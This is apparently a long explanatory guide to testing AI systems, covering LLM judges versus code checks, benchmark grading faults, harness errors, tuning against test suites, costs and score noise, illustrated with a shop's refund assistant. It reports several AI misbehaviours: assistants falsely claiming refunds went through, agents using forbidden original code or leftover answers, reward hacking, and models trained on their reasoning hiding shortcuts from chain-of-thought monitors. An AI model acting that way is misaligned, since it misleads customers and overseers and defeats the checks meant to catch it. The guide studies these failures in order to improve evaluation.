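One passage explained cold bridging, the loss of heat through gaps in insulation, by saying that heat and cold "travel across that bridge". The NIST assessor and Sonnet both gave it a 2, but all the programs gave it a 0 because they searched for phrases like "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". The shop's refund check misses "You'll see the $48 within five days" for the same reason.

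The researchers also tried four ways of correcting the programs with labelled errors, and none improved agreement on new passages. Likewise, if an engineer adds a pattern for each missed promise, the next promise may use different words. If the new patterns don't raise the catch rate on fresh replies, she should stop adding them and leave promises to the judge.

### What carries over to a product failure

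PAJAMA's accuracy is weak evidence of how well code would detect false refund claims. Its programs read only the question and the answer, and they give higher scores for signs of quality such as precise numbers, specific details and a clear structure. "I've refunded $48 to your card" has those qualities whether or not the shop sent the money. Such programs could easily score that false claim above an honest "I couldn't issue the refund".

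The scores also come from comparisons, where one of the two answers is always better, whereas failures in product testing are usually a small minority. If a check judged 78% of both good and bad conversations correctly, and 20 of the shop's 200 daily refund conversations were bad, it would catch about 16 of the bad ones and wrongly reject about 40 good ones.

Researchers mainly use relevance labels to rank search systems, so individual errors matter less because they partly cancel out over thousands of documents. Without any labels, ExecJudges agreed only moderately with NIST about individual passages, yet on web passages it ranked the search systems in nearly the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 is an identical order). The shop can't rely on errors cancelling out if it wants to find the individual customers who are still waiting for their money.

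Programs that judge search results can also look for the query's distinctive words, which relevant passages tend to repeat, whereas a false refund claim doesn't have to contain any particular word. The largest gains over a trained classifier came on queries about a named person or thing. When the researchers tried one program for all queries, agreement fell to roughly chance, so the programs depended heavily on terms specific to each query.

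In other ways, detecting the refund failure is easier than these tasks. The shop's code can check the refunds table, which answers half of the question exactly, while the programs in both studies had only text. The same assistant also writes all the replies and probably repeats the same phrases. Advani's results on false success, the most relevant available, favour code too, since his word-pattern detector did better than any of the LLM judges he tried. For under a dollar, the shop could have a strong model write several detectors from its labelled replies and compare them with the engineer's patterns on replies that neither the model nor the engineer has seen.

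## How code checks pass bad work and fail good work

A code check always gives the same verdict on the same output, which makes its mistakes hard to notice. When a reply is a close call for an LLM judge, rerunning the judge will sometimes reverse the verdict, which hints that something is wrong. The shop's reply check accepts "I've refunded $48 to your card" for a $4.80 refund every time the engineer runs it. Running the assistant more times narrows the margin of error around the pass rate, but if the check is wrong about one kind of reply, the pass rate will still settle on the wrong number.

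### Correct answers that fail

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, rose from 42% to 95% because of different agent software and repairs to the grading. Scores published by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran the original test, allow a rough estimate of each effect. Its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.2% with the leaderboard's own agent software, and its page *Claude Code* lists 77.8% for the same model with Anthropic's less restrictive software. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's team repaired the grading by rescoring answers by hand. The 77.8% score probably predates those repairs. If so, the software accounts for about 36 points of the increase and the repairs for about 17, which is slightly more than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 with the same software. The grading faults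 were therefore large enough to hide the difference between two models.

False fails can also put models in the wrong order. On the METR tasks whose graders required more than the stated target score, models that ignored the target did better than models that followed it, according to Anthropic.

An audit of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, found a similar mismatch. If a task doesn't say where to save a script but its tests look in one particular folder, an agent can fail even though its script works. Anthropic says that when a current model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

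Thresholds cause false fails too. In Wahi's compliance suites, agents had to quote the part of a contract that broke a rule. The check compared the agent's quotation *A* with a human reviewer's quotation *B* by dividing the words they shared by all the words in either:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

A quote passed if its overlap with the reviewer's passage was at least 0.5. Suppose the reviewer marked a passage with 60 distinct words and the agent quotes only the 25 that matter. All 25 match, but the overlap is 25/60, or 0.42, so the agent fails. Any exact excerpt with fewer than half the distinct words in the reviewer's passage fails, even though people who read such excerpts considered them correct.

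In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests reject good work. Coding agents had to rebuild features of real programs whose earlier versions had contained security holes. The researchers ran two sets of security tests, one written by the programs' maintainers and one by models, on 2,450 working solutions.

| | Maintainers' tests | Models' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
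| Secure solutions rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Tasks where the tests rejected every secure solution | 33 of 183 | 4 of 183 |

When the maintainers' tests failed correct repairs, it was mostly because the tests required a detail of the original repair. For example, a page can stop an intruder by refusing the request or by redirecting it, but a test that accepts only a refusal will fail a secure page that redirects. The models were told to test whether the attack worked, and 87% of their test suites did, compared with 48% of the maintainers'.

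These results don't prove that models write better tests than people. The maintainers wrote their tests to protect their own code and had no reason to allow for other solutions. Their tests had a false-fail rate of 12.0% when they checked the attack's effect and 20.7% when they checked the repair's outcome. The researchers also treated a verdict as correct whenever both sets of tests agreed, which happened on 93% of solutions, so the table leaves out any mistake that both sets made.

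### Wrong answers that pass

Most of the evidence on false passes comes from programming benchmarks, where researchers can often test a suspicious answer by running it. SWE-bench gives an agent a real software project and a description of a problem, then runs the project's own tests on the agent's patch (its proposed change to the code). Developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, so they may not catch every wrong one.

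One SWE-bench task concerns a function that fits a curve to two lists of paired values, *x* and *y*, some of which may be missing. The original test covers only data with missing values in both lists. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test but fails when only *x* has a missing value.

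In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for more cases like this. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, then read the cases where an agent's patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. Together with repairs to the harness, this exposed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had passed, 176 in SWE-bench Lite (a selection of 300 tasks) and 169 in SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks). The two selections share some tasks, so the total may count some patches twice.

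The extra tests showed that 26 of the Verified tasks had inadequate tests, even though 93 professional developers had reviewed that selection for OpenAI. People reading a test can see what it checks more easily than what it leaves out. OpenAI has since stopped using Verified.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 of them, or 20%, failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

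Some of those rejections are debatable. One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it but failed a new test with a password that wasn't text, because they left out a conversion that the developers' fix included. The paper's summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords.

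The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that required details of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before counting 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. They also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error, but had no category for acceptable patches that were wrongly rejected.

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another audit, PatchDiff, in which people examined 77 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified but behaved differently from the developers' fixes. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The 20% in *SWE-ABS* is only the share of patches that failed a stricter set of tests. Some of those patches may be acceptable, and the stricter tests will have missed some wrong ones.

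A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The best agent solved only 46% of SWE-bench Pro, yet stronger tests on 150 of its tasks cut scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Those 150 tasks included only ones that at least one agent had passed, so the drop looks larger than it would on the whole benchmark.

Tests seem to work better when their writers expect wrong answers. AtCoder runs programming contests and grades each entry with hidden tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, checked 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted on 106 problems. They gave coding agents each problem's description and one correct solution, and had them write new tests without seeing the official ones or the programs being checked. One agent's tests exposed 589 faulty programs (2.9%), and five agents' tests together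 exposed at least 906 (4.4%).

A program that failed a new test wasn't automatically wrong, because the test could be at fault. The researchers therefore checked two things:

- *The input had to obey the problem's rules.* A program that puts tasks in order may rely on a promise that no two tasks each have to come before the other. Giving it such a pair proves nothing. The researchers dropped 1,094 accused programs because every input they had failed on broke the rules, more than the 906 that remained.
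- *The expected answer had to be right.* They took it from eight programs that AtCoder had accepted, then compared disputed answers with those of a larger group. This cleared 125 programs, 123 of them on one problem.

The official tests were still better overall. Among programs that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 1,136 faulty ones that the first agent's tests missed.

The rates for AtCoder and SWE-bench aren't directly comparable, since contest programs are short and written by people, and the audit left out problems with several valid answers. But part of the gap is probably because contest organisers write tests to catch wrong answers.

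Tests can also be weak because the system under test wrote them. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) had agents add features to a numerical library and write tests for them. They warn that passing those tests doesn't show a feature is complete, since the agent may have built the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. The library's existing tests are harder to pass by accident because they generate random inputs and usually compare the results with those of a trusted program. The lamp shop could similarly vary the order number and amount in its staged tests, so an assistant couldn't pass by always refunding $48.

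### Faults in the harness

A good check can still produce a wrong score if the harness runs it badly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes between whether a check can tell good work from bad and whether it ran properly on the right work.

SWE-bench has both passed bad patches and failed good ones. Its harness read a log to determine which tests had passed, and it sometimes mistook a comment in the log for a test name. In *UTBoost*, Yu and colleagues found such errors in more than half the tasks in both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Correcting them, without adding any tests, showed that 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified had wrongly passed.

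Wu and colleagues recount an older case from research on automatic bug-fixing, an audit of a system that repaired PHP, the software that runs programs written in the PHP language. The repaired copy of PHP helped run the tests that judged it, so a bad repair could affect its own test results.

Wahi reports a harness fault that made a broken prompt win. His software was testing different prompts for a judge, and one had lost its grading criteria. The judge's answers no longer contained any scores, so the harness silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for every quality. The original judge had often given 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 happened to be slightly closer to the human scores, with an average error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96. The software therefore chose the broken prompt as the best, and nobody noticed the mistake until a person checked. An agent's score could also fall to zero even though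 its answers were correct, because after another prompt change it gave them in a format the harness couldn't read.

Files left over from earlier runs can inflate scores much more. In one of Wahi's contract suites, such files contained the expected answers, and an agent that could read them passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment. Across six suites, runs with access to old results always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35% and 89%. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests from records of previous attempts. Earlier runs can also lower scores, for example by using up memory that later runs need.

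Even if every verdict is right, the harness can combine them wrongly. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a mistake in the statistical model lowered recent models' results by up to 20% and earlier models' results by less. The mistake had therefore also made progress look faster than it was.

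### Testing the checks

Teams can test their checks and harness in much the same way as they test the product. Each method finds different faults:

| Method | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run a reference solution, which must pass | Impossible tasks, wrong expected values, broken set-ups | Good answers that differ from the reference |
| Run known-bad outputs, which must fail | Checks too weak to catch a failure the team has already seen | Failures nobody has seen yet |
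| Alter a good answer on purpose and compare the verdicts | Details that the check ignores or is too strict about | Alterations nobody thought of |
| Start every run in a clean environment | Leftover files and records | Answers available elsewhere, such as online |
| Include a case that no honest run can pass | Leaked answers, whatever their source | Runs that use leaked answers only some of the time |
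| Report unreadable output as an error | Default scores, and crashes counted as fails | Output that the harness misreads without noticing |
| Read traces behind passes as well as fails | Faults nobody anticipated | Faults too subtle for a reader to spot |

Reference solutions and known-bad outputs work best together, because the reference solution exposes a check that rejects everything and the bad output exposes one that accepts everything. Wang and colleagues kept a set of security tests only if at least one test failed on the vulnerable version of the program and passed on the repaired one. Both runs also had to finish without technical errors, since a test that fails because of a missing software package doesn't show whether the program is secure.

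A reference solution is more likely to expose gaps in the instructions if the person writing it has read only the task description and not the test. An engineer who knows that the test looks in a particular folder will save her script there and never notice that the instructions don't mention it.

Software engineers call testing with deliberately altered code "mutation testing", and *SWE-ABS* gives some evidence of its value. New tests written by a model rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for relevant lines of code that no test had yet run raised the number of tasks only to 198, because a test can run a line without checking its result. Adding tests designed to catch deliberately faulty patches raised it to 251. Yu and colleagues also used altered patches that were still correct to identify tests that were too strict.

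A clean environment has to exclude the solution as well as old results. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 runs in which agents could still reach the original code, and found that agents retrieved and used it in 16% of those runs, although the prompt forbade this. For their own evaluation, they removed the copies of that code, graded each solution in a fresh environment and discarded any changes the agent had made to files that the tests used.

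Wahi discovered by accident that an impossible test case can expose leaked answers. A faulty test required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation of the contract rules. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, so an agent that passed must have seen the expected answers. Wahi now includes such a case on purpose and investigates any perfect score. The team has to leave that case out of its reported pass rate, and Wahi acknowledges that an agent could avoid detection by failing it deliberately.

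Unreadable outputs need their own category because both of the usual ways of handling them distort the score. Suppose 81 of 100 runs pass, nine fail and ten produce output that the harness can't read. Counting the ten as fails gives a pass rate of 81%, and leaving them out gives 90%. The true rate could be from 81% to 91%, so the engineer should find out what happened in those ten runs before anyone reports a pass rate.

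People naturally read the failures when a score disappoints, but these can reveal only false fails, so somebody has to read passing traces too. If 20% of passes are wrong, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one wrong pass. At AtCoder's rate of 2.9%, the chance is about 25%, and the reader might still miss the fault. Reading probably works better for refund conversations, where the reviewer can compare the reply with the table, than for long programs.

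### Trying two of these methods on the refund check

The lamp shop's query for staged tests passes if order 4417 has exactly one processed refund of $48. The engineer first runs the reference solution, the script that issues this refund.

The script also shows the engineer when a later failure isn't the assistant's fault. If a developer renames "processed" to "settled", the query will reject the reference solution in the next test run. But this works only if the script issues the refund through the same tool as the assistant, because a script that wrote "processed" directly into the table would still pass after the rename.

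Next, she changes the result of the reference run, one detail at a time. The support lead decides what the verdict should be for each change.

| Result of the run | Right verdict | Original query | Revised check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of $48 (the reference) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No refund | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A refund of $4.80 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Two refunds of $48 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
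| The right refund, plus another $20 for the same order | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| The right refund, plus $48 for another customer's order | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| $40 for the lamp and $8 for postage, as separate refunds | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| The right refund, but the reply says that it failed | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** |

The original query gets four of the eight wrong. It ignores refunds that don't match its conditions, so the assistant could give away money on other orders without failing the check. It also rejects a refund made in two parts, even though the customer gets the right amount.

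The revised check compares the whole table before and after the run. Each row holds an order number, an amount in cents and a status:

```python
from collections import Counter

def refund_ok(before, after):
    added = list((Counter(after) - Counter(before)).elements())
    removed = Counter(before) - Counter(after)
    return (
        not removed
        and all(order == 4417 and status == "processed"
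                for order, cents, status in added)
        and sum(cents for order, cents, status in added) == 4800
    )
```

The check passes only if every new refund belongs to order 4417 and has gone through, the new refunds add up to $48, and the older rows are unchanged. The engineer keeps the altered results and, whenever somebody edits the check, runs it on them.

Checking the table can't catch the last case, where the customer gets her money but the assistant tells her the refund failed. The shop's reply check would miss it too, because its patterns match only claims that a refund has gone through or is on its way. The engineer needs a separate test for replies that wrongly report a failure, since a customer who believes such a reply may ask for the money again.

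## Tuning the system against its own tests

The shop built its suite to improve the assistant, so the engineer will also use the scores to decide which changes to keep. She edits the assistant's prompt, reruns the tests and keeps the edit if more of them pass. A prompt tuner does the same automatically and much faster. Companies that train models also use test results as a reward, adjusting the model itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

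A grader's mistakes do more harm when a team keeps whichever version of its system scores best, because the mistakes then affect how the system behaves and not only its measured score.

In the staged test where the refund tool returns an error, the refunds table looks the same whatever the assistant tells the customer, so only the reply check can distinguish an honest reply from a misleading one. That check rejects "I've refunded $48 to your card" but accepts "You'll see the $48 within five days", which is also misleading. A tuner might try two edits, one telling the assistant to admit that a refund has failed and the other telling it to give customers a date for their money. Both could get a perfect score. If the tuner happens to keep the edit about dates, the assistant will give a misleading reply that passes the check whenever the refund tool fails, instead of only occasionally.

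### Two wrong turns in contract review

Something similar happened twice in the contract suites that Wahi describes.

One incident began with a bug in the program that imported human reviewers' decisions. The program searched each record for a particular piece of text and, if the text was missing, labelled the contract clause acceptable, even when the reviewer had written the opposite. It labelled one agreement compliant even though the agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction. The agent correctly pointed out the omission, but the suite counted this as a false alarm. The tuner then removed the "false alarm" by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. As a result, a bug that would otherwise have lowered the agent's score on one contract left it without its tax rules for every contract.

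In the other incident, an LLM judge compared the agent's explanations with the reviewers' and heavily weighted certain standard terms. The tuner changed the prompt so that every explanation began with the same preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more accurate at finding faulty clauses.

The percentages probably come from few cases. Suites of this type had at most 19 cases, so if each percentage comes from a single suite, 23.1% is three out of 13 and 80.0% is at most 12 out of 15. The original score may also have been too low. Wahi reports that this type of judge once failed an agent that had found the right clause and given a valid reason, because the explanation lacked a standard phrase. Some of the increase may have come from correct explanations that the judge had been rejecting. Even so, a team looking only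 at the score would have thought the agent had become much better at its job.

### Training on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write a program that hard-codes the answers its tests expect. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI found that a monitor that read the reasoning detected such shortcuts much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

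Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run in which a model's written reasoning could affect its reward. The table sets two of the measurements to 100 at the start of training for easier comparison.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
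| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen mentions of shortcuts fall by 61%, even though signs in the solutions suggested that shortcuts had become about a quarter more common. If those signs are a fair measure of actual shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 on the table's scale.

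Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same in that run, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. The comparison isn't evidence that such training also caused the additional shortcuts, which the model might have learned anyway. The result also comes from one small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

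Developers can also expose the reasoning to training by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to Anthropic's reward system. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time.

The reasoning was useful evidence partly because the model gained nothing by leaving shortcuts out of it. Once training gave the model a reason to leave them out, reasoning that mentioned no shortcuts no longer meant that the model had done the task properly. A team can still tune against a check, since the check usually exists to help fix what it detects, but the team should keep at least one other measure of the same failure out of the tuning. For instance, the lamp shop could tune on its judge's verdicts while the support lead continues to read random conversations,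 as long as the results of that reading are never used for tuning.

### Defences and what they miss

Wahi's later system inspects each proposed edit with ordinary code, has another model review it, and then reruns the suite. The suite includes a *holdout*, a group of cases that the tuner never sees. A person can also read the winning edit before anyone uses it. The table compares how these defences would deal with the two incidents and with a prompt that has memorised its test cases.

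| Defence | Reversed labels | Wording the judge favours | Memorised test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Misses it if the bug reversed those labels too | Misses it if the same judge grades the holdout | Can catch it if the holdout is large enough |
| Undoing edits that lower the score | Misses it, because the score rises | Misses it, because the score rises | Misses it, because the score rises |
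| Code that inspects the edit | Misses it unless a check protects the deleted rules | Misses it unless a check limits such wording | Catches copied text if a check looks for it |
| A person reading the edit | Catches it if they know the rules are needed | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |

#### Holdouts

A holdout mainly protects against memorisation, and a small one does even that poorly. With eight cases, each is worth 12.5 percentage points. A system that passes six scores 75%, but its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

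Suppose every case in the holdout passes, and then an edit breaks 10% of the requests that the assistant used to handle correctly.

| Cases in the holdout | Value of one case | Chance that none of them breaks | Chance that at most one breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 66% | 95% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 43% | 81% |
| 19 | 5.3 | 14% | 42% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.5% | 3% |

The last column matters because a rerun alone could change Wahi's results by one case. A team that ignores one-case drops for that reason would miss this damage 81% of the time with eight cases.

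Most of Wahi's holdouts had only four to eight cases, and he treats them as checks for gross failures. He uses no holdout for suites of fewer than 20 cases. In his largest suite, tuning raised the score by 11.1 points on the 81 cases available to the tuner and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. He considers the similarity good evidence of a general improvement. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, so the result is encouraging but could still be due to chance.

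A holdout also becomes less useful each time somebody uses its score to choose a version, just as a judge's development set does. Wahi's software records only the overall score on the holdout cases and never shows the tuner which ones failed, which slows this decline but doesn't prevent it.

#### Undoing harmful edits

Wahi's software undoes an edit if the pass rate falls on the cases used for tuning. It undid six edits in about 50 rounds. The largest drop was from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewing model had approved all six, so its approval was a poor substitute for running the tests.

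But an engineer who compares only total scores will keep an edit that fixes three cases and breaks two, even if one of the two is a false refund claim. The lamp shop could have a short list of tests that no edit may break, whatever the total. A test that usually passes can fail by chance, so the engineer should rerun a failed test before rejecting the edit.

#### Code checks that a judge can't overrule

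The code check normally rejects an edit if it adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or alters the required output format. The reviewing model can't overrule a rejection. This protects the system when the reviewing model would wrongly approve a persuasive edit, but only against problems that somebody thought to check for.

The rules can also conflict with the instructions given to the models. In Wahi's system, the instructions allowed up to three new examples per edit, but the code allowed only one. The code rejected two edits for having too many examples, although both had followed the instructions.

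Wahi counts 13 automatic rejections and reversals. He includes the prompt that had lost its grading criteria, although he says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. That prompt had won because ordinary code replaced unreadable scores with a 3, so a tuner can exploit a mistake in code as well as one in a judge. His report doesn't compare this system with one that lacks these defences, so it is hard to tell how much harm they prevented.

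#### Reading the winning edit

The person reading an edit can ask whether it would still be right if the team replaced every test case. Wahi gives the example of a limit on the length of a contract. The rule is sound if the number comes from a published standard, but it may be wrong if the tuner chose the number because three failing contracts happened to exceed it. The wording can be identical in both cases, so the reader has to find out where the rule came from.

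Reviewing changes to a prompt takes knowledge of the subject. An engineer might think deleting some tax rules is just tidying up, while a contract lawyer would probably object. Limiting the size of each edit helps, because people are more likely to read two changed instructions carefully than a whole new prompt. When training changes a model's weights, there is no readable edit, so people have to read the model's outputs.

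### When tuning is safe enough

None of this is a good reason to stop tuning, because tuning is also how most products improve. hamel.dev recommends turning important failures into tests, using the results to guide changes, and rerunning the tests to see whether the system improved. Its authors spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in the projects they worked on.

A team without a suite still adjusts its product to some signal, such as the latest complaint or the last few conversations somebody read. Those signals can mislead it too, as users' thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI. A suite at least lets the team examine its labels and measure its graders' mistakes.

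Somebody should examine the labels before tuning starts, beginning with the failing cases, because the tuner will try to change those. In the tax incident, the reviewer's written comment contradicted the label, so a person comparing the two would have found the bug.

The team also has to measure the judge's error rates again after tuning, on fresh replies from the new version. The old rates may no longer apply, because the tuner favours versions whose replies the judge accepts, even when those replies are bad. Suppose 20% of the lamp shop's refund replies are bad, and tuning changes their wording, and the judge then catches 30% of them instead of 60%. If the judge still accepts 95% of good replies, the pass rate will rise from 84% to 90% although the assistant is no more truthful. The support lead should label the fresh replies without seeing the judge's verdicts.

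A very high score is another reason to look more closely. hamel.dev warns against optimising for high pass rates and suggests that a suite with a 70% pass rate may be more informative than one with a 100% pass rate.

A team needs more of these precautions when it tries more versions or when a mistake could do more harm. If the engineer makes one edit to soften the assistant's tone, rerunning the suite and reading a few replies is probably enough. If a tuner tries 50 versions of the refund instructions overnight, the engineer needs checked labels, a substantial holdout, fresh labels afterwards and a careful reading of the winning edit.

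If the support lead has no time to label new replies, the engineer can restrict the tuner to staged tests that compare the refunds table before and after each run. The score then depends only on the table, so more persuasive wording can't raise it. The tests also need to include similar cases where no refund is due, or the assistant could pass by refunding everybody.

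## The cost of running a suite and the noise in its results

Fresh labels, bigger holdouts and repeated runs make a score more trustworthy, but they require money or expert time. If the lamp shop has 200 staged conversations and one LLM judge, and its engineers run the suite ten times a day, they will run 60,000 conversations in 30 days.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the judge | 150 labels at three minutes each | 7.5 hours, once |
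| Running the assistant | 2 cents a conversation | $1,200 a month |
| Running the judge | $0.00156 a call | $94 a month |
| Renewing labels | 100 examples at three minutes each | 5 hours each time |
| Investigating false alarms | 20 a day at five minutes each | 50 hours a month |

The judge's price comes from Li and applies to short inputs of about 600 tokens. The other figures are assumptions, but they show that the judge may account for little of the total cost. Five hours of labelling at $50 an hour would cost $250, more than twice the judge's monthly bill. Replacing the judge with code would save the $94 and the relabelling, but the shop would still have to run the assistant and read the alarms.

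### What long conversations cost

Agent traces can be far longer than 600 tokens. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested shopping assistants on 160 simulated conversations each. A language model played the customer and then graded the transcripts on several qualities. One run cost $94 on average, or 59 cents a conversation. That $94 is as much as the lamp shop spends on its judge in a month, and it excludes the cost of the assistant, which used more tokens than the simulated customer and the grading combined.

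The most expensive judge prompt, which checked for unsupported claims, used about 23,000 tokens per call and cost 11 cents a conversation. At that price, the lamp shop's judge would cost about $6,700 a month. The shop avoids most of that cost because its refund judge is given only the messages and the refund records.

For coding agents, running the system is often the main expense. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for one pass through several public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which uses ordinary code to grade its 500 tasks, cost $715 to $935 depending on the model. The most expensive benchmark cost up to $2,270.

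Shi and colleagues reduce this cost by stopping a run once a small classifier, trained on other agents' runs, predicts the result with high confidence. This saved 13–26% of the steps but changed an agent's pass rate by one or two points on average, as much as many of the improvements a team might want to measure. Early stopping also wouldn't suit the refund failure, because it would skip the end of the conversation, where the false claim usually comes.

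Prompt caching can save more, because providers charge less for input they have recently processed. A long conversation therefore costs less if each call begins with the same text as the last. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run with one coding agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because of caching. Caching also makes it affordable to have an agent look for broken tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of auditing a 500-task benchmark at $200 to $400, less than the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified.

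### A cheap judge on everything and a strong one on a sample

A company with heavy traffic can have a cheap judge grade every conversation and a strong judge grade only some of them. In Li's cost model, a cheap call costs $0.000195, one-eighth of the price of a strong one. If the company has *L* conversations and the strong judge grades *S* of them, the cost as a fraction of using the strong judge on everything is

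(0.000195*L* + 0.00156*S*) / 0.00156*L* = 0.125 + *S*/*L*

With two million conversations a day and a 10% sample, the company would pay 22.5% of the full price, or $702 a day instead of $3,120.

The cheap judge may miss the failure entirely. Li simulated a decline in one quality on one topic, using outputs that the cheap judge rated highly and the strong judge didn't. A monitor that combined all the topics never detected a mild version of the decline, even when the strong judge graded 30% of the outputs. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of sampling.

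The lamp shop could have the same problem. Refunds make up a tenth of its 2,000 daily conversations, so if the share of bad refund replies rose from 10% to 30%, the overall pass rate would fall by only two points. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 refund conversations, with six bad ones instead of two. The shop would do better to use most of its strong-judge calls on refunds.

Letting the cheap judge select which outputs go to the strong judge doesn't solve this, because the cheap judge can be confident and wrong. One such rule in Li's tests worked only because it sent so many outputs to the strong judge that it cost 87–89% as much as grading everything with the strong judge. The sample therefore needs to include conversations that the cheap judge passed with high confidence.

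Li's cheapest complete setup cost 21% of full grading but missed most declines on the hardest topic. A more reliable setup, which also regraded anchors to detect changes in the judge, cost about 64%.

### Why the same system gets different scores

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding-agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much an unchanged system's score varies. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

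Small differences between runs can quickly lead to different results. In two runs of one task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and wrote a broken patch, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task.

Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. Lowering the temperature can also change how well a system works. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature but 20.4% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

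Anthropic describes two measures for repeated runs. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs passes, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If a case passes 75% of the time and the runs are independent, then

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

Pass@k is useful when someone can try several answers and keep one that works, as a programmer can with patches. The lamp shop's customers get only one reply, so pass^k better measures whether they can rely on the assistant.

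These formulas apply to one case at a time, and putting a suite's average pass rate into them gives the wrong answer. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, a coding agent using the model Devstral 2 passed 63.5% of tasks in an average run. If every task had that same chance of passing, the agent would pass 10% of tasks in all five runs and 99% at least once. The agent actually passed 49% of tasks in all five runs and 76% at least once, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

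On harder tasks, the gap between the two measures can be large. An agent tested three times on *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times.

### The margin of error on 100 cases

A score also depends on which cases are in the suite. Miller treats them as a random sample of all the requests the system might receive. If a share *p* of *n* cases passes, the 95% margin of error is about

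1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

If the assistant passes 90 of 100 cases, the margin of error is ± 5.9 points, so a rise to 93% could easily be due to chance. With 400 cases, it would be ± 2.9 points.

That formula assumes the cases are independent. If the shop writes 20 situations and rewords each one five times, it has 100 cases but may learn little more than it would from 20. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. A reported margin of ±6 points would then need to be ±10 to ±15.

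When a team just wants to know whether particular cases still work, as with many regression tests, only the variation between runs matters (Wang 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

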